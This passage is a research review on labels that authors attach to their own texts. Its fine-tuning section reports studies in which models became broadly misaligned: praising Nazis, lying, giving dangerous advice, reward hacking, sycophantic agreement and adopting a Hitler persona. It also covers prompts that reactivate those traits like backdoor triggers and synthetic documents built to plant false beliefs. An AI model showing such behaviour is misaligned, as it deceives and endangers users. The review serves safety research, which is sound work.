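The users' own answers worked best with all three models. Their lead over the experts' guesses is less certain, because results with those guesses varied by about three points between runs. The test also measures whether answers are consistent rather than whether they are true, so a user who always chose the most cheerful answer would be easy to predict, whatever their real mood.

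Most of the questions in this comparison are about the user's mood, which is quite different from a document's purpose. Three of the researchers belong to Echo Group, the company behind the chatbot, and have an interest in the result because the company has a labelling service. Users earned eight cents per answer, and some sent spam just to trigger more paid questions. Ma and colleagues excluded the users they caught, but the spam shows that payment can motivate people to misreport.

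Eight cents per label was still less than half of what they estimate for a Mechanical Turk or expert label. At eight cents each, labels for a billion documents would cost $80 million. The method also works only for new text, because the author has to be present to answer.

### Emotions as writers report them and as readers see them

A reader's guess may differ from an author's label because the reader misunderstood the text or because the author left out something the reader needed to know. Studies of emotion separate these two reasons. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts, each with text and an image, from 1,101 people, who named the emotion they had felt about an event and the emotion they had expressed in their post about it. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers then guessed what the author had expressed.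 The scores below are averages over six emotions, and random guessing would score about 0.17.

| Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reader with another reader | 0.57 |
| One reader with the author | 0.47 |
| Majority of three readers with the author | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, with the author | 0.49 |
| A small model trained on other authors' labels, with the author | 0.51 |

Readers agreed with one another more than with the author, and taking a majority vote of readers barely improved agreement with the author. The gap was especially wide for joy, with agreement of 0.82 between readers and 0.58 between readers and authors. Developers often judge the quality of inferred labels by how well annotators agree, but these results show that annotators can agree on an interpretation the author did not intend.

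Some of the missing information was never in the posts. Authors had also described the events behind their posts, and when Bagdon and colleagues trained the small model on these descriptions instead of the posts' text, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Readers also did better when they had correctly worked out what happened. They scored 0.61 on the quarter of cases where their account of the event was closest to the author's, and 0.34 on the quarter where it was furthest.

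In about 10% of posts, the author's label for the main emotion they had felt differed from their label for the one they expressed, and readers' scores were 0.25 lower on those posts. If a form had only one field for "the emotion", authors' answers would mix the two. A label for purpose could have the same problem, since the writer of a sponsored review may present it as information while hoping to sell the product. The form would have to specify which of the two purposes to label.

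The earlier study by Li and colleagues used 28 categories, including "neutral", and let people choose several for each post. Its 123 authors supplied 729 posts. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race had an average F1 score of 0.32 against the author's labels, compared with 0.28 for other readers and 0.40 for language models. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no difference. Guesses matched best when a post contained words such as "happy" or "thank you". They were often wrong when a post had few verbal clues, such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove.", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism.

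Li and colleagues also doubted some of the authors' labels, because many authors chose "neutral" for posts with clearly emotional wording and a few labels looked spurious. The researchers kept these labels because no outsider can verify what an author felt. Their survey, unlike Oprea and Magdy's, did not require a written explanation that a third person could assess.

Agreement is also poor in longer exchanges. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, compared participants' reports of their own emotions with outsiders' labels and found an average agreement of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But disagreement does not always mean that someone is wrong. As *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out, two annotators may choose related emotions because the passage contains both.

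The models in these comparisons are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Li and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ma and colleagues used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably infer more from the same text, though they would still lack the information the author left out.

### Content warnings that authors set themselves

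Fan fiction provides author-declared labels on a much larger scale. The fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own (AO3) has four standard warnings: graphic violence, major character death, rape and underage sex. Authors whose stories contain any of these must either use the warning or state that they have chosen not to warn. They can also add tags in their own words, but AO3 enforces only the four standard warnings because its staff cannot be responsible for the accuracy of every tag. The option not to warn is useful for training data because it separates authors who decline to answer from those who declare that none of the four applies.

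For *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (2023), Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues collected 7.9 million works from the site and found that about half had warnings from their authors. The works had 53 million free-form tags, 9.7 million of them distinct. Volunteers on the site link tags that mean the same thing, and the researchers used these links to sort 41 million of the tags by whether they matched any of 36 warnings. Their sorting agreed with manual sorting about 95% of the time on two samples. Authors therefore do not need to choose tags from a fixed list, as long as somebody organizes the tags they write.

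The researchers then trained classifiers on about a million works to predict the authors' warnings from the text. The best one had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40. Its F1 score for pornography was about 0.88, but scores for rare warnings, many of them for kinds of discrimination, were between 0 and 0.2. The classifiers were simple by current standards, and some used only the beginning of each work.

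Authors' warnings are sometimes easier to predict. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues report an earlier experiment, limited to violence, that reached F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9. A warning for violence usually applies only if violence appears in the text, so the author's declaration adds less information than it would for sarcasm.

Readers often disagree about whether a passage needs a warning. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues had three people judge each of 4,135 short passages for one of eight warnings. All three wanted a warning for 9% of the passages, none did for 54%, and they disagreed on the other 37%. Among passages judged for violence, one annotator wanted a warning for 9% and the other two for 25% each. Prompted language models assigned warnings more often than classifiers trained on the annotators'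 judgments, possibly because developers had trained the language models to avoid harm.

An author's warnings also reflect only one reader's sensitivity. Authors who like horror may not notice that a scene would disturb other people. The same study cautions that authors' warnings may contain errors too, so a mismatch with a classifier does not prove the classifier wrong.

Other researchers treat authors' tags as reliable. *FicSim* (2025) uses them as the standard for how similar two stories are, and *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses warnings on 306,111 works to study recommendations. These uses don't test whether the tags are accurate.

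A classifier trained on labels from one community of authors may not be enough to label unlabelled text from the rest of the web. *TWeddit* (2026) reports that a tool trained on fan-fiction authors' warnings had an F1 score of only 0.37 on stories from Reddit, compared with 0.76 for the best model trained on labelled Reddit stories. The type of story and the source of the labels both changed, so the study does not show which caused the drop.

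### Attributes that authors can judge and attributes that readers can

Authors are better placed to label what they had in mind, while readers are better placed to label the text's effect on other people. Supporters of author labelling accept this limit. Ma and colleagues write that identifying hate speech requires a third party, and Li and colleagues list toxicity and hate speech among the tasks that benefit from several readers' views.

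| Attribute | Better judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Author | The text may hide it |
| Belief | Author | A writer can state something without believing it |
| Irony | Author | Readers miss some of it and see some that is not there |
| Emotion | Author for what was meant, readers for what came across | The two often differ |
| Events in a story | Either | Anyone who reads the whole text can check |
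| Harm and offence | Several different readers | The effect varies from reader to reader |
| Quality | Readers | Authors have a stake in the answer and cannot easily see their own text as a stranger does |

The experiments on irony and emotion directly compared authors' labels with readers' guesses. The rows for purpose and belief are extrapolated from those findings because the attributes are similar. None of the studies asked authors whether a document was meant to inform, persuade or entertain and then had readers guess, and the purpose of a manual or a news report may be so plain that readers would nearly always be right. None of the studies tested quality either, so that row is based only on reasoning.

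Authors know best what they believe, but their beliefs can be wrong, so someone who sincerely believes a false medical claim can honestly label it as information. A text written with good intent can also be harmful, because a joke can hurt people its author never thought about. A single reader is not a reliable judge of harm either, as the errors on African American English show. A developer could ask the author whether a text is a joke, have several readers judge its effect, and record the two separately.

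### From better labels to a better-trained model

These studies treat the author's label as correct, so other people and models could match the author but not do better. That is a reasonable standard for intent, but it does not show that a language model would learn more from authors' labels.

Whether authors' or readers' labels are better for training could depend on the user. In the sarcasm data, readers did not recognize 30% of the tweets that authors labelled sarcastic, so a model trained on authors' labels might produce many jokes that readers would miss. A model trained on readers' labels would learn from tweets that most readers found sarcastic, although 45% of those tweets were not meant sarcastically. That model could be better for a user who wants an audience to notice the sarcasm.

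For a user who wants sincere text, the readers' labels have a different fault, because 7% of the tweets that readers called sincere were sarcastic. A model could learn the literal claims in those tweets as things people believe. The authors' labels would exclude them, but 13% of the tweets that authors called sincere looked sarcastic to readers. A model trained on the authors' labels might therefore sometimes write sincere text that people misread. The choice of labels depends on whether the developer cares more about what writers believe or about how readers understand the output.

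The authors in these studies also had little reason to lie about their sarcasm or emotions, and many of their labels went through quality checks. Authors might label their work differently if they expected the label to affect how a model used it.

Ma and colleagues trained a product recommendation system on authors' labels. They used about 50,000 of the authors' answers to prepare the models that guessed what users wanted, and then showed advertisements in the chatbot. Users clicked on 7.52% of these advertisements, compared with 1.40% of another company's banners, but a language model had written the advertisements to fit each conversation, which could explain much of the difference. The researchers did not run the same system with labels from experts or language models, so the result does not show how much the authors' answers contributed.

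## Fine-tuning experiments in which the training text states its purpose or its falsity

An accurate label is useful only if it changes what a model learns from the text. Fine-tuning experiments can test this because they are small enough for researchers to train one model on texts that state their purpose and another on the same texts without the statement. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so the results show how models respond to labels but not whether authors would label their texts honestly.

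### Insecure code requested for a class

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

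A control dataset contained the same code, but the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing flawed examples to teach a course on secure programming. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated reason explained the assistant's behaviour without implying malicious intent.

This control comes close to a test of an intent label. The code was identical in both datasets, so a classifier that read only the code could not have told them apart. The model also had no way to check the stated reason, and the researchers had made up the classes. However, the control's messages asked for flaws as well as giving a reason. An assistant that supplies flaws on request does not deceive anyone, so the request alone might have been enough to explain the result.

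Dubiński and colleagues later found that the protection was incomplete. They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom dataset seven times and asked each model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Almost none of the answers were misaligned with ordinary prompts, but 7.1% were when the prompt said that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either prompt. When GPT-4o was trained on the classroom dataset, only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned even with the class prompt.

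The same study gives a rough idea of what happens without a stated purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled its training data. Without that instruction, the rate was at most 2.1%, so an ordinary test would have shown little wrong with this model either. The gap between 7.1% and 43.3% does not measure the benefit of stating a purpose, because the two rates came from different prompts.

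### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned the idea behind the control into a general method called inoculation prompting. They add a one-sentence request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leave it out when the model is in use. Both groups published in October 2025 under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

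Tan and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they used a sentence about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

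In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When trained without any added sentence, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the sentence about Spanish was added to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. This resembles conditional training with Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" tokens, except that here the wanted text needed no label.

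The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, though they still wrote such code. The same sentence worked for models trained on unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had also caused some broad misalignment. Liking recorder solos isn't malicious, so a label can change what a model learns even when it doesn't describe the text accurately.

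Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In each, the training answers taught a useful skill together with an unwanted trait.

| Task | Unwanted trait | Sentence added in training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs | A request for such code |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | An instruction to score those reviews higher |
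| Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong | A statement that the user's solution is correct |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Abuse | A request for a mean or harassing reply |

Suitable sentences reduced the trait in all four tasks without much loss of the skill. In the programming task, every training answer cheated on the test, but with two of the four sentences tried, the trained model still did better than it had before training. It could learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these answers without adopting the cheating.

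In the third task, the added statement was a true label, because the user was always right in the training data. Without this label, the model learned to agree with users in general. Adding it made the model agree less often with users who were wrong. Sentences that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but most of these sentences did not reduce its agreement with wrong answers. A label may therefore have to name the exact trait the developer wants to contain.

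Wichers and colleagues also added the sentences to training data that did not contain the unwanted trait, which wrongly labelled good text as bad. In these small experiments, performance on the tasks did not fall significantly, but the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

### Why the trait stays with the label

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the added sentence makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. The training loss shows how this could work. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and a training step pushes that token's logit upward in proportion to

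$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial \ell} = 1 - p$$

where $\ell$ is the token's logit. Suppose a model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 5% after an ordinary request and 80% after a request for flawed code, and treat the line as a single token. The push is 0.95 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, about a fifth as strong. The model also makes this smaller adjustment while the request is in its context, so it can learn to write flawed code only when someone asks for it.

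If this is right, the sentences that best bring out a trait before training should also suppress it best afterwards. Wichers and colleagues measured both effects for each sentence and found correlations of 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for the other two tasks. The programming figure comes from Mixtral, a model already trained to follow instructions. But surprise is only part of the explanation, because the sentences in the original programming experiment worked even though none of them brought out any cheating before training. An example of cheating code also brought out none in Mixtral but inoculated it well.

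The prompt's meaning matters too. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled an effective prompt but did not mention errors in the code, and it gave no protection against emergent misalignment. They also trained a model to speak Spanish whenever its prompt began "You are Bob." In a second round of training, the name worked about as well as an explicit sentence about Spanish. A matching experiment with "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect. A label can thus acquire its meaning from earlier training. A label such as "satire" would have to do so if a developer represented it with a new control token.

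In a comment on the project's post, *Inoculation prompting*, one project member rejected the original theory that the added sentence works by making the instructions agree with the behaviour. The member's view is that the sentence makes the model's behaviour worse than the behaviour in the training data, so training does not reinforce it. For example, if a model would cheat in 95% of its answers after the sentence and 80% of the answers in the data contain cheating, training reduces the model's cheating when the sentence is present.

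Some of the effect may come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that training with a fixed but arbitrary prompt can also keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent, which they call conditionalization. This affects useful traits too, so a skill learned from labelled text may appear less when the label is absent. They could not determine how much of the reported benefit comes from conditionalization, because the amount depends strongly on the setup. Varying the wording of the prompts sometimes restored useful traits but often made the method much worse at suppressing bad ones.

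Conditionalization cannot explain all of the results, because unrelated sentences, including the placebo, worked much less well than relevant ones. It does matter for author-declared labels, since a developer who used a "satire" label to keep false claims out of ordinary answers might also find that the model was witty less often without the label.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

A model that has learned to show a trait only after a certain label may also show it after similar text. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence and then tried other prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant" both produced misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code.

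Even a prompt that means the opposite of the training prompt can trigger the trained behaviour. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts that shared the data's unusual formatting. Training with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten runs. But when the test prompt included the same sentence, the rate was close to 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The results varied greatly between runs. With a different training sentence, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

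Accurately describing the task in the training prompt did not prevent misaligned answers. For a dataset called Obvious Lies, the prompt said that the model gives obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and is truthful and helpful otherwise. After training with this prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time when the prompt was present. The rate fell to about 12% when the model had written the training answers itself, and prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning then had no effect. Pretraining on web documents lacks this advantage because the model did not write them.

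A model can also learn a condition that nobody labelled. Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison, so the subject of a recipe indicated whether it was poisonous. After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt was about a fishing trip. Even if authors label their texts accurately, a model may rely on other features that correlate with the label.

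One possible remedy is a label that ordinary text is unlikely to resemble. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label instead of a typed sentence. None of the 1,040 typed prompts tested put the Qwen model into the internal state that the label produced. The method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and no typed prompt brought much of it back. It did worse on two tasks that Wichers and colleagues had used. Models trained this way agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with a typed prompt, and when the learned label was present they wrote more harassing replies.

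A special token does not stop other prompts from raising misalignment if recognizable words surround it in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a "quarantine" token inside several sentences in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. On questions similar to the training data, the misalignment score was 0.21 with the default prompt and 0.51 when the prompt contained the token. Prompts about a sandbox or a simulation raised it to 0.38 and 0.43. Negating the sentence often still produced misaligned behaviour, although the effect varied widely in strength between runs.

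Other failures occur in training. Wichers and colleagues found that the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked far less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out the trait they name, possibly because models refuse harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" and brought out more misalignment.

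The sentence may also have to be specific. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general sentences work well in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers, while the fine-tuning experiments needed specific ones. To write a specific sentence, a developer must know in advance how the model will misbehave. Author-declared labels may have an advantage here, because authors know what is unusual about their texts.

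### Documents marked as false

Labels have been less effective at stopping models from absorbing false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on invented documents to make it treat a false claim as true. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tested 24 claims at four levels of plausibility. One of the least plausible, which they call egregious, was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A more plausible one was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.

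After training, the models repeated the claims, used them in practical tasks and calculations, and usually defended them when another model argued against them for four turns. Slocum and colleagues then added different warnings to the training texts and measured how much the models still accepted the claims.

| Marking in the training text | Format | Effect on egregious claims | Effect on more plausible claims |
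|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the document is synthetic and meant to instil a false belief | Documents | Weaker acceptance | Little or none |
| The same sentence, with a summary of the false account and a list of what is false in it | Documents | Weaker acceptance | Little or none |
| A note that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Documents | Weaker acceptance | None |
| A note in a message that the information is false | Conversations | Weaker acceptance | None |
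| A summary of the false account and an instruction to pretend it is true | Documents | No acceptance | Substantially weaker on one test |
| A statement that the account is false and an instruction to pretend it is true | Conversations | No acceptance | No acceptance |

When Slocum and colleagues asked models directly whether a document marked with a warning was trustworthy, the models easily identified it as false. Training on the document still made them more likely to accept its claims. A model that can interpret a label when asked therefore may not use it during training.

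Only an instruction to pretend, given in a conversation, fully prevented the models from accepting the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then stores the false information as part of a role, and its normal answers do not change. This resembles inoculation, because in both cases the prompt asks for the behaviour that the training answers demonstrate. But comparing the two kinds of warning does not show whether the word "pretend" itself made the difference, because the last experiment also used conversations in which the assistant played along.

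Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the models accepted the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat, but it changed more of the text than changing the attribution did.

These results suggest that a model would probably not absorb the claim in a satirical or fictional story about a ministry rationing laughter, labeled or not, because it conflicts with so much else in the training data. A deadpan story about a minister's resignation is more plausible, so the model might absorb its claim despite a "satire" label. But Slocum and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of documents that all supported one claim, and a single satirical article would have far less influence, with or without a label.

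### False claims without a stated reason

Teaching a model to state something false can also affect how it answers unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

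They then taught the model false versions of 12 news events, using two datasets. For the first, a language model wrote answers after being told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, it wrote answers based on a coherent account of a world in which the outcome was true. The second dataset made the trained model accept the false outcome more fully and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

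Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured acceptance with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether it represents a statement as true. Among models trained on the first dataset, misalignment was higher when the probe still ranked the true fact well above the false one. The correlation was 0.96 after excluding one exceptional claim about Pluto. They infer that misalignment comes from a conflict between what the model outputs and what it represents as true. The correlation supports this, but some other difference between the facts could affect both measures.

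Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the instructions before training, so their experiment did not compare two visible labels. The model was trained only on the answers and learned to state falsehoods with no stated reason. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, kept the instruction to pretend in the training text. Keeping the reason might also have reduced the misalignment in the Villegas-Suarez experiment, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a description of the task suppressed the misalignment that deliberately wrong trivia answers otherwise caused under ordinary prompts.

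The experiment also shows a limit of inferred labels. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of those in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A method based on the model's internal state detected that the facts were false, but it could not identify which version would cause more misalignment. A writer who declared an answer deliberately false would supply information that the harm classifiers missed.

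### Tags that prove reliable

Slocum and colleagues' warnings relied on the meaning of words, but the tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues put before statements about famous people's aliases were random strings, so the model had to learn during training which tag to rely on. This effect, which they call implicit meta-learning, appeared in several families of language model, in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. Among the Pythia language models, it became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also depended on word order. When the alias did not come before the famous person's name, the effect mostly disappeared for direct questions about who an alias was.

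One proposed explanation is that learning a statement with the reliable tag also improves the model's answers about the person it describes because, after the first stage, the update on the statement points in a similar direction to the updates that would teach the correct answers. The two directions are less similar for statements with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this difference before the model had seen any of the new statements. Their result supports the explanation but does not show what caused the difference.

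The model probably does not store each statement's tag and look it up when answering, because simple classifiers could not recover the tag from the model's internal state in the main experiment. The tag seems to affect how the model stores a statement, and the model may later have no record of where the statement came from. If author-declared labels work in the same way, a developer who discovered that a label was false could not correct the error just by changing the label in the prompt.

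A smaller experiment replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage of training. When asked who an alias was, the model relied more on the "is" statements. When asked about facts such as the person's country, it did not distinguish between "is" and "is not" statements. An ordinary negation, like the warnings on false documents, did not reliably stop the model from learning the information that followed.

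### A possible explanation for the mixed results

These experiments seem to conflict, since meaningless tags and a request for insecure code affected what models learned, but plain warnings that a document was false had little effect. One possible explanation is that a label affects learning only if earlier training has taught the model to continue text differently after that kind of label, but none of the experiments tested this.

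Chat models are trained extensively to follow requests and play roles, so a request for flawed code or an instruction to pretend immediately changes their predictions. They can then learn the new behavior as a response to that request. A warning above a document changes the likely continuation much less, because the text below it still presents the claim as fact and the training loss rewards predicting that text whether or not it is true.

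Random tags have no effect at first. They became useful in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data because relying on the right tag helped the model predict answers elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues' data contained no documents that the model would have predicted less well by treating the marked claims as true. The model's existing knowledge could still have counted against egregious claims, which may be why warnings worked better on them.

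The longer warning summarized the false account, which should have made the document less surprising, as an inoculation prompt does, but the model still learned plausible claims from it. Making the text predictable is therefore not enough to prevent the model from learning its claims. The label may also have to attribute the text to a role that the model keeps separate from its normal answers.

If this explanation is correct, labels such as "satire" and "fiction" would work best when a model sees them throughout pretraining, along with reliable documents on the same subjects. The model could then learn that claims with these labels are poor guides to what other documents report. Adding the labels only to a late batch of documents might change the style of the model's output, but the model might still absorb the claims. A direct test would first train one of two models on data in which the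 label predicts that other documents will contradict the claim, then train both models on the same labelled false documents.

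## How accurate self-declared labels have been on the web, in app stores and in journals

The researchers who ran the fine-tuning experiments wrote the labels themselves and knew which ones were true. A model developer who gathered labels from millions of authors would depend on their honesty and care. Site owners, app developers and scientists already describe their own work for search engines, stores and journals, and outsiders have checked some of these descriptions.

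### Keywords written for search engines

The keywords meta tag is a line in a web page's code where the owner lists the page's subjects. Early search engines used it to decide which searches a page matched. Visitors never saw the tag, so an owner could add popular but irrelevant words to gain traffic without making the page worse to read.

Google (2009) announced that its web search did not use the keywords meta tag for ranking. In the announcement's example, a site owner named Bob adds the name of another company, AliceCo, to his own tag, and this does not affect Google's results. Google had by then ignored the tag for years, and according to a later note on the post, it still doesn't support it. There is no error rate for this case, so it shows only that the best-known user of these labels decided it didn't need them.

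Google kept using the description tag, which site owners also write, for the short text under a search result. Searchers can read that text and compare it with the page, so a false description is easier to notice than a false keyword.

### Website ratings and app privacy labels

Voluntary content ratings for websites failed mainly because few owners used them, so the accuracy of the labels hardly mattered. From the late 1990s, the Internet Content Rating Association and its predecessor asked owners to fill in a questionnaire about nudity, violence and language and add the resulting label to their site's code. Parents could then set a browser to block sites by rating. Most owners had nothing to gain from rating their sites. With most sites unrated, parents could either block most of the web or allow unrated sites and get little protection. The association's successor ended the scheme in 2010.

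App stores solved the problem of uptake by making labels compulsory. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and the store shows their answers to users. Developers can make an app look safer by leaving something out, but outsiders can partly check the labels from the app's network traffic. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) recorded the traffic of 1,687 labelled apps and found that at least 276 (16%) sent data their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers only opened the apps and did not use them.

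In 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' privacy policies and found major discrepancies for 16. That check is weaker, because a policy is also the developer's own statement, and the developer may reserve more rights in it than the app uses. Neither figure measures dishonesty, because apps often contain code from advertising companies, and a developer may not know everything that code sends.

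### Disclosure of AI use in cancer journals

Many scientific journals ask authors to declare whether they used AI to write a paper. As with an intent label, the author knows the answer, but a reader can infer only part of it from the text. Researchers can compare these declarations with the output of a detector, a classifier trained to distinguish AI-written from human-written text.

Evanko and Di Natale reported on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, presented at a congress on peer review in September 2025. They used manuscripts from before the release of ChatGPT to measure how often their AI-text detector raised false alarms. It flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from that period (0.22%) and 2,749 of 11,959 from 2024 (23%). At the earlier error rate,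 no more than about 26 of the 2024 flags would be false.

Alves (2025) writes in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years*, a report on the congress, that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI, but doesn't say whether this is a share of all authors or only of those with flagged abstracts. If nearly 25% of all authors disclosed AI use, the disclosure rate could roughly match the detection rate. If the figure covers only authors with flagged abstracts, most of them didn't disclose it.

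Even on the second reading, not all the authors who disclosed nothing broke a rule. The detector could not distinguish text that AI had written from text that it had edited or translated. AACR (2025) requires authors of meeting abstracts to disclose AI that they use "to produce new text". For manuscripts, revising or translating one's own text is apparently an exception to the full disclosure requirement, according to a copy of the policy in Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*. An author who wrote an abstract in Korean and had a chatbot translate it could therefore trigger the detector without having to declare anything.

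Authors may still have had a reason to hide their use of AI. Editors rejected manuscripts with flagged text before peer review substantially more often than others, wherever the authors worked. This may be because weaker papers contain more AI text, but an author who saw the pattern could reasonably expect that admitting AI use would hurt a paper's chances.

### Declarations and detectors compared article by article

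In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) give the counts that the AACR study lacks. They ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025 and searched the acknowledgments for statements that a language model had helped with the writing. The journal has a policy on disclosing AI use.

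| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with writing disclosed | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not disclosed | 189 | 7,047 | 7,236 |
| Total | 195 | 7,056 | 7,251 |

Only 3.1% of the flagged articles had a disclosure. However, the detector also flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles before chatbots became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles throughout the period, about 70 of the 195 flags would be false.

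The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors admitted using AI. It looks for articles with more than 10% AI text, so light editing may not trigger it. These two kinds of error affect any estimate of how many authors used AI. Let $u$ be the share of articles with AI help, $s$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of other articles that it flags. Then

$$\text{share flagged} = s\,u + f\,(1-u)$$

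In March 2025 the detector flagged 11.3% of articles. If $f$ is 1% and $s$ is 40%, as it was among the 15 admitted cases, $u$ is about 26%. But that value of $s$ rests on very few cases. If $s$ were 20%, $u$ would be 54%, and if $s$ were 60%, $u$ would be 17%. The gap between use and disclosure is large in all three cases, but the detector's flag rate alone does not determine its size.

In economics, declarations and detectors also disagree because they often cover different uses of AI. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied working papers, which economists circulate before publication, from 24 series. Among those issued since 2022, about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use, and about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose. The overlap was only modestly greater than expected by chance. About four in five of the disclosures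 that gave enough detail concerned code, data or analysis. Using AI for these leaves no trace in the style of an introduction, so a declaration and a detector can disagree about a paper even when both are correct.

### How the question affects the answer

Disclosure rates depend heavily on how and where authors have to answer. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI help with writing. By early 2025, the share of text that they estimated to be AI-generated was about 40 times the share of papers with a disclosure. Their method estimates AI use across groups of papers and cannot identify individual ones, so the ratio does not give the exact proportion of AI users who disclosed. They searched only the methods and acknowledgments, so they would have missed declarations under a separate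 heading.

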